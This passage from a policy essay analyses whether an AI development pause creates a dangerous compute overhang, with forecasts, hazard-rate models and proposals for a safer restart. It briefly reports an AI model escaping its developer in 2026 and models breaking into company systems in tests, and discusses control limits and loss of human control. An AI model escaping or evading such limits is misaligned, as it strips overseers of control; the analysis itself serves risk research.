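- Half of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate are running by June 2027. The developer has a tenth of them, slightly less than OpenAI's share of running chips at the end of 2025, and gives half of its own to the new model in the first month.

These assumptions give roughly one million copies without a pause (0.75 to 1.5 million). For growth after that, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model rises about 3.4-fold a year. The table also includes growth at half that pace and the 4.6-fold rise Epoch AI measured in the year to mid-2026.

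| Launch | Yearly growth in capacity | Copies in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, June 2027 | not applicable | 1 million |
| After a pause, March 2029 | 1.8-fold | 2.9 million |
| After a pause, March 2029 | 3.4-fold | 8.5 million |
| After a pause, March 2029 | 4.6-fold | 14 million |

An agent that never stops works as many hours a week as 4.2 full-time employees. In the middle case, the developer could therefore add the working hours of about 36 million people in one month, compared with about four million without a pause. Hours are a poor measure of output because agents work faster than people but do not always work as well.

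The developer could do this without building anything. Its chips would already be running older models for customers, and engineers could load the new model onto those chips.

Without a pause, the developer would have just as many chips in March 2029, and probably better models to run on them. But the number of copies at this level of capability would have grown gradually, from one million to 8.5 million over 21 months. After a pause, all 8.5 million could start in the first month, so the company and everyone else would have less chance to discover problems while there were fewer copies.

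A slower restart would delay the launch but make it larger. If the developer took 50 weeks instead of ten to finish the model, computing capacity would grow for 30 months instead of 21, and the developer could run about 21 million copies in the first month.

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. A model that costs three times as much to run would have a third as many copies, with or without a pause. Running a model might also become cheaper during the pause. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, but part of that comes from better chips and part from new models, so multiplying the table's figures by 13 for each year would be wrong.

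Customers might not have work for so many agents. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that demand has been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, but Li and Bye still see a risk of a glut. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Customers would have to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion to buy just a fifth of the projected computing power at current prices.

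Slow adoption could then have the unwelcome effect of freeing copies for research inside the company at little extra cost. Research would not need a large share of the chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that a leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million very fast copies for AI research. On the assumptions used here, 6% of the developer's compute would run about 120,000 copies in June 2027 and about a million after the pause.

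### Misuse and loss of control

Criminals can misuse a model before the rest of the economy adopts it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the freely downloadable model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Slow deployment of fixes helps attackers, because people remain vulnerable until they install them.

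So far, more capable AI has not visibly increased harm to individuals. Epoch AI and Ipsos polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share experiencing cyber incidents after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. That is reassuring about everyday cybercrime, but three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

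Loss of control can also begin before anybody outside the developer uses a model. The escape that led OpenAI to halt training in September 2026 did not depend on customers adopting the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control by limiting what it can do, even if its goals are not what its developers intended. Those limits also have to work from the first day inside the developer, where researchers often let their strongest models run code.

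### Agents that do whole projects

AI adoption is slow in large part because people have to divide work between themselves and AI. An agent that can complete a whole project avoids some of this delay, because a client can send it the same instructions it would give a freelancer and receive a finished product.

AI has improved quickly at such work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months before. A jump of that size could change a freelance market within months, because clients choose a supplier for each project.

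Many jobs would change more slowly than freelance work. Freelance projects are unusually easy to hand over because the client has already separated them from the rest of the business and written down what it wants. An employee may need to know colleagues, use confidential records or take legal responsibility for a decision. Fable 5.2 still failed on most projects in the index, so clients would have to check its work. Hong's test of models on the work of Epoch AI's staff also suggests that change would be slower in many jobs.

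### Which harms would be delayed

Slow deployment delays harms that require many organizations to change first, such as large job losses in hospitals, banks and government offices, or accidents caused by relying on AI in medicine or air traffic control. If those changes take five years, it matters little whether the model behind them improved over three months or twelve. The delay would be shorter for companies that had built AI into their work during the pause, and shorter still for freelancers whose clients could switch to an agent for the next project.

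Some harms could happen without wide adoption, including cyberattacks by a small group, a model escaping from its developer's systems, a runaway acceleration of AI research, and a sudden gain in power for the company or government that has the strongest model first. Protection against these harms has to come from the developer's security, limits on who can use the model, and defenses already in place when the model is ready.

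## Whether faster progress after a pause would be more dangerous

The fourth premise of the overhang claim is that passing through a range of capabilities quickly is more dangerous than passing through it slowly. This can be false. Fast progress gives people less time to learn how to control each new model, but it also shortens the period in which they depend on models they don't fully control. Which effect is larger depends on how safety research works and where the danger comes from.

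### Learning from slightly stronger models

Belrose's 2023 argument against a pause starts from the way engineers make any complicated system reliable:

1. Almost nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. Researchers observe what a model does wrong, choose a correction, test it and try again.
2. This works best when each new model is only a little stronger than the last. Most of what researchers know still applies, and they can use older, well-tested models to help check the new one.
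3. During a pause, researchers can test their ideas only on old models, so safety research slows down.
4. A jump at the end of the pause skips many of the small steps. Researchers have less time to find the faults in each new model, and the old models may be too weak to help.
5. If the jump costs more learning than the pause provided, the pause has made AI more dangerous.

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, comes from sudden takeoffs. As evidence for the third step, she cites the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose models to study. She thinks most of the theories they produced were useless or misleading.

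That comparison has become weaker. Belrose wrote when GPT-4 was the strongest model, and she found it hard to imagine how it could be much better aligned. In a pause starting at the end of 2026, researchers would be studying models that have broken into real companies' systems during tests, so they would have plenty left to fix. Gan also notes Amodei's argument that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. The third step is therefore doubtful for a pause of a year or two, though it may hold for a much longer one.

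Institutions also learn from experience. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord points out that people met weak versions of cars and guns first and learned from accidents they could manage. If five years of AI progress arrived in one year, society might skip the moderate failures that usually lead to safety rules. Carlsmith (2026) similarly worries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the progress stored up in an overhang could harm a civilization that has not adapted to it.

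Suppose a regulator needs nine months to investigate a new kind of accident and write a rule. During two years of progress at the usual pace, it could finish two rules and start a third. If the same progress took six months after a pause, every new model would come out before the regulator finished its first rule. The regulator could use the pause to hire staff and prepare, but only for problems it already knew about.

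### When a jump costs safety time

RobertM assumes, for the sake of argument, that researchers learn most from powerful models. Even then, he argues, an overhang reduces the time they have only if developers use it up faster than AI would have passed through the same stages without a pause. People who expect most safety progress to come just before superintelligence usually expect that period to be short, perhaps a couple of years. Developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, to shorten that period by much.

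He adds that a pause directly gives people more time. If AI would otherwise have become dangerous in 18 months, a two-year pause that holds gives them at least six extra months.

A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a pause lasts *P* months, and the takeoff period would have lasted *U* months without it but lasts only *R* months after it. Let *w* be the value of a month of safety work on the old model, as a share of the value of a month during the takeoff period. The pause increases the total amount of useful safety work if

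w · P + R > U

Gan's catch-up formula supplies the lengths of the takeoff period, which would be 18 months without a pause.

| Pause at the start | Takeoff period afterward | Takeoff time lost | Value a paused month needs to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 6.8 months | 56% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 11.5 months | 48% |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 14.4 months | 40% |
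| 60 months | 1.0 month | 17.0 months | 28% |

For a two-year pause, Belrose is right if researchers learn less than about half as much from a month with the old model as from a month of takeoff, and RobertM is right if they learn more. This threshold falls as the pause gets longer, because a jump can never take away more than the original 18 months. But researchers would probably also learn less each month as they ran out of things to discover about the same model.

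Perhaps only the last part of the takeoff period matters much, because the most dangerous abilities appear there. Without a pause, the second half of the capability index takes only 2.9 months, so a jump can't shorten it by much. After a two-year pause, it takes 1.4 months. If those months count fully and each earlier month counts only a fraction *w* as much, the pause still adds useful time as long as *w* is above about 11%.

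Belrose's argument is stronger if takeoff would have been slow without a pause, as she expected. If takeoff would have lasted 36 months, a 12-month pause shortens it to about 26, so each paused month has to be worth 83% of a takeoff month to make up for the lost time. Someone who expects AI to improve very rapidly with or without a pause has less reason to fear that a pause will waste the crucial period.

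### Danger per month and danger per step

The danger depends on how safety time is spent, as well as how much of it there is. Economists who study catastrophes use a *hazard rate*, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%.

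Gan divides the hazard in two, using a distinction Nick Bostrom made in 2014. *State hazard* is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. For example, the longer the model is in use, the more chances it has to escape. *Step hazard* is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

If *h* is the state hazard at capability *F*, *k* is the step hazard and *v* is the speed of progress, then the total over the whole climb, before any protection from safety research, is

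H = ∫ (h(F)/v(F) + k(F)) dF

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time AI spends at each capability level, so it halves the risk from state hazard. The risk from step hazard stays the same, because AI still passes through the same range of capabilities. On this accounting, speed by itself never adds danger. A permanent halt would avoid the remaining steps, but a pause followed by a restart only postpones them.

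The overhang worry requires a further assumption, that taking the steps faster makes each one more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, allow for this by letting the monthly danger of developing new technology vary with the speed of development raised to a power, *z*. Suppose that at the normal speed AI takes 12 months to cross some range of capabilities, with a hazard of 1% a month, and that after a pause it crosses the same range four times as fast:

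- Normal speed: 12 × 1% = 12%
- Four times the speed: 3 × 1% × 4^z

If *z* is 1, the monthly danger rises in proportion to speed, and the total is 12% in both cases, which corresponds to an 11% probability of catastrophe. If *z* is 0, speed doesn't affect the monthly danger, and the faster crossing's total is 3%, with a probability of catastrophe also of about 3%. If *z* is 2, the faster crossing's total is 48%, which corresponds to a 38% probability of catastrophe.

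Limited testing could push *z* above 1, though nobody has measured *z* for AI. Suppose a safety team can properly test one new model a month, and that a tested model carries a 0.5% risk and an untested one 2%. A company that makes 12 models in a year can have them all tested, for a total hazard of 6%. If it makes the same 12 models in three months, nine of them go untested and the total is 19.5%. This restates, in terms of hazard, Belrose's argument that skipping parts of the feedback loop makes each step riskier.

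Governments might respond to faster progress by spending more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, once a society is already sacrificing some consumption for safety and chooses the best policy, faster development lowers total danger as long as

z < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly danger falls when society gives up consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If both are 2, faster development is safer for any *z* below 3. This is partly because one safety measure can cover several experiments, as when health officials monitor wastewater for new diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this benefit, since other measures, such as protective equipment, have to be bought separately for each laboratory. After an AI pause, governments would also have to respond within weeks or months to get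 the benefit.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high. A business blog post, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), takes the paper as an argument against technological pauses in general, reasoning that waiting only prolongs exposure to existing dangers. But the post also quotes a passage from the revision that supports the worry about overhang. According to that passage, faster growth makes the transition riskier if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

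The paper is also mainly about speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole, whereas an AI pause would hold back one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve at the same rate regardless of progress in the dangerous technology. Speeding up only the dangerous technology then increases total danger, and in the worst case makes catastrophe certain. If AI safety depends mostly on years of research and institution-building, a fast restart after a pause could resemble that example. But the pause would also give protective measures more time to improve.

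### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Gan quantifies this accounting in a model where catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The scenario uses Lifland and colleagues' judgment that the probability of catastrophe is 75% over an 18-month takeoff at full speed. The hazard is split equally between state hazard and step hazard. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, after capability passes the middle of the index.

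Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points. The wait adds 0.028 to the total hazard, because the world keeps running the existing model. But compute accumulates during the pause, so the company then moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels. That reduces state hazard by 0.201, about seven times what the wait added, and leaves step hazard unchanged.

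Nearly all of the benefit of this pause therefore comes from the jump. If compute had also stopped growing, the company would have resumed at its old pace, and the pause would have raised the probability only from 75% to 75.7%.

The later a pause begins, the more dangerous the existing model is while the pause lasts. By month 12.8, that model is nearly ten times as dangerous per month as the model at the start, and a 12-month pause adds as much danger while it lasts as it removes afterward. Any pause that begins later raises the total danger. With Gan's inputs, a pause that begins in month 16 raises the probability of catastrophe to about 89%.

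Gan acknowledges that this result depends on *z* being 1. The table below extends the calculation to longer pauses and to a *z* of 2. Both columns keep the probability without a pause at 75% and assume that safety research achieves nothing.

| Pause at the start | Probability of catastrophe if *z* is 1 | Probability of catastrophe if *z* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 70% | 78% |
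| 24 months | 65% | 85% |
| 36 months | 62% | 95% |

With the same jump, a three-year pause is clearly helpful in one column and disastrous in the other. A 12-month pause switches from helping to harming when *z* is about 1.6, which is only moderately above proportional. The testing example shows how easily a shortage of safety staff could have such an effect.

The 75% starting point changes the size of these effects but not their direction. Gan notes that in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5% to 10%. If the probability at full speed were 10%, the same 12-month pause would lower it by only about 1.2 points. The effect also depends on the length of the takeoff. With a 36-month takeoff and the original 75%, the pause lowers the probability by 2.3 points, and it has to begin before month 30 to help at all.

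### A pause in which safety research continues

The results change greatly if researchers use the pause well. In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces every later hazard by the same proportion. At the usual 5% share of compute, a month of research reduces them all by 8.3%. Gan chose the 8.3% figure to match another judgment by Lifland and colleagues, who think that requiring companies to show outside assessors that their models are safe enough would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

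If the company moves all its capability research compute into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast. A 12-month pause of this kind at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the company then develops AI at the original pace. If a similar pause starts six weeks later, and the company then resumes with its full research share and develops AI faster, the probability is 20%.

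The jump now does harm, because a company that takes longer over each stage after the restart has more time to build safety knowledge before the most dangerous models arrive. If safety research achieves nothing, taking longer has no such benefit, and it is best to get through the dangerous stages quickly. Belrose and RobertM both assume that time is useful for safety. If they are right, Gan's model suggests that the pause is very valuable but that the overhang reduces its value.

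Where the freed compute goes matters even more than the pace of the restart. A 12-month pause in which all compute serves customers lowers the probability by only about 12 percentage points, even if it starts at the best time. The company still learns something by watching its models in use, but only at half the usual speed. A pause that moves the compute to safety research lowers the probability by about 55 points. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the reduction is about 6 points for the first pause and 21 for the second.

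These large reductions depend on two assumptions that favor an early pause. The first is that researchers never run out of useful things to learn from the old AI, which Belrose disputes. The second is that everything they learn keeps its full value for stronger models. Gan tests a version in which half the knowledge loses its value over the takeoff period and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. In this version, the best time for the pause moves from the start to month 9.2, but waiting until then only lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 27%, and a pause in the last few weeks of the takeoff period can do more harm than good.

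The most important number is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan's figure comes from a forecast of what one policy would achieve, so using it as evidence that safety research works would be circular. It can show how much would follow if the forecast were right.

### How wider views of pausing treat the overhang

People who have written at length about pauses treat the overhang as one consideration among several. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The surgeon may improve with time, but the patient may die waiting. Considering only people alive today, he finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

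Bostrom prefers a short pause late in development, whereas Gan finds late pauses dangerous. The danger in Gan's model comes from having a powerful AI system in use, so developers would face less of it if they kept the system under tight control during the pause. They could meanwhile study the system they most needed to understand. A short pause would also leave little time for an overhang to build up. Besides overhang, Bostrom's worries about badly run pauses include political polarization and a temporary halt becoming a permanent ban.

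Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is more favorable to restraint. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably slow down a lot as it approached very powerful AI, and that people should at least build the means to do so. He mainly fears that an international agreement would concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments, and he lists overhang as a lesser concern.

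Carlsmith also rejects the picture behind the overhang claim, in which a single pause produces a lot of safety progress and the race then resumes as before. He prefers restraints that continue at every new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step once developers meet the safety standard. He considers safety research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, the main purpose of restraint.

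Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause suggests that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a good case for lifting it. He accepts that a moratorium could let compute pile up and leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ends. But he thinks it could also become normal and discourage speculative investment, which would make it easier to keep. RobertM similarly expects a pause to reduce demand for the inputs to AI.

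Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, take the danger from overhang seriously but still support strong limits. They estimate that a rival could catch up in about a year, which would limit how long the leading country can pause alone and give it a reason to hurry when it resumes. Their other options, which allow some progress to continue, are minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a delay before companies may use a new model in their own research, and a limit on the monthly risk each company may create.

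None of these writers treats the overhang alone as enough reason to reject every pause. They disagree more about how much safety research can achieve in the time available, whether governments can be trusted with the powers a pause requires, and how much people lose while they wait for AI's benefits.

### Ways to make a restart safer

Limits on chips would weaken the first premise, that inputs build up during a pause. Governments could restrict sales of new AI chips as well as training, and Ord suggests going further up the supply chain, to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. Such limits would reduce what a developer could do by cheating during a pause or on the first day after it. But chips have many other uses, and better methods would still accumulate if research continued.

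Slowing chip growth can also make a pause more dangerous in Gan's model. If safety research achieves nothing and *z* is 1, the smaller overhang means the company spends longer among the most dangerous models. Limiting chips makes sense for people who think that time helps safety or that rapid steps are riskier than slow ones, and most supporters of a pause believe at least one of these.

Rules on how developers divide their compute, if they stay in force after the restart, weaken the second premise, that developers can turn inputs into capability quickly. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which at least 70% of compute serves customers and at least 25% goes to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Gan tests a slightly looser version, with 7.7% for capability research, and finds that the takeoff takes 30 months instead of 18. This split lowers the probability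 of catastrophe by about 59 percentage points if safety research is productive. If safety research achieves nothing, the split raises the probability by about 5 points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model.

Moving compute to customers only during a pause does not reduce the build-up, because the company keeps its chips. It might help a little with the fourth premise by giving people practice with AI before stronger models arrive. Moving the compute to safety research instead addresses that premise much more directly, though an inspector would find it hard to tell some safety research from capability research.

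The third premise, that a pause ends abruptly, would not hold if regulators raised the cap in steps. If developers had a 57-fold overhang at the end of a two-year pause, and regulators let them triple their effective compute every three months, using up the overhang would take about a year, or slightly longer because chips and methods would keep improving. Researchers could study each model before the next one arrived, which would restore much of the feedback that Belrose thinks a pause would destroy.

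Belrose objects to relying on a gradual ending because, even under a careful schedule, the compute developers could legally use would grow faster than it would have without the pause. Tying each increase in the compute limit to safety evidence, as Carlsmith recommends, would be safer than tying it to the calendar, but it would require an authority able to refuse an increase when the evidence was bad, even as rivals outside the agreement caught up.

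Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, counters the third premise at the level of countries. The United States and China would restart together, so neither would have to rush to respond to the other. The duty to publish new methods also reduces the chance that one company secretly gains a decisive advantage. But the build-up would last five years, so the plan relies heavily on the agreement lasting until the restart and on some control over the pace afterward. If *z* is well above 1, an early collapse of the agreement could be worse than never having had one.

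A ceiling on monthly risk targets the fourth premise directly, because it makes a company slow down whenever its danger gets too high. Lifland and colleagues suggest a limit of 1% a month for each company, with compliance judged by outside assessors. Such a ceiling can backfire when safety research is weak. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the ceiling delays development by 25 months and raises the total probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points, because a lower monthly risk can add up to a higher total if it lasts much longer. Gan's ceiling, about 4.9% a month for three companies together, would still allow a 77% probability of catastrophe over 30 months if the danger stayed at the limit throughout.
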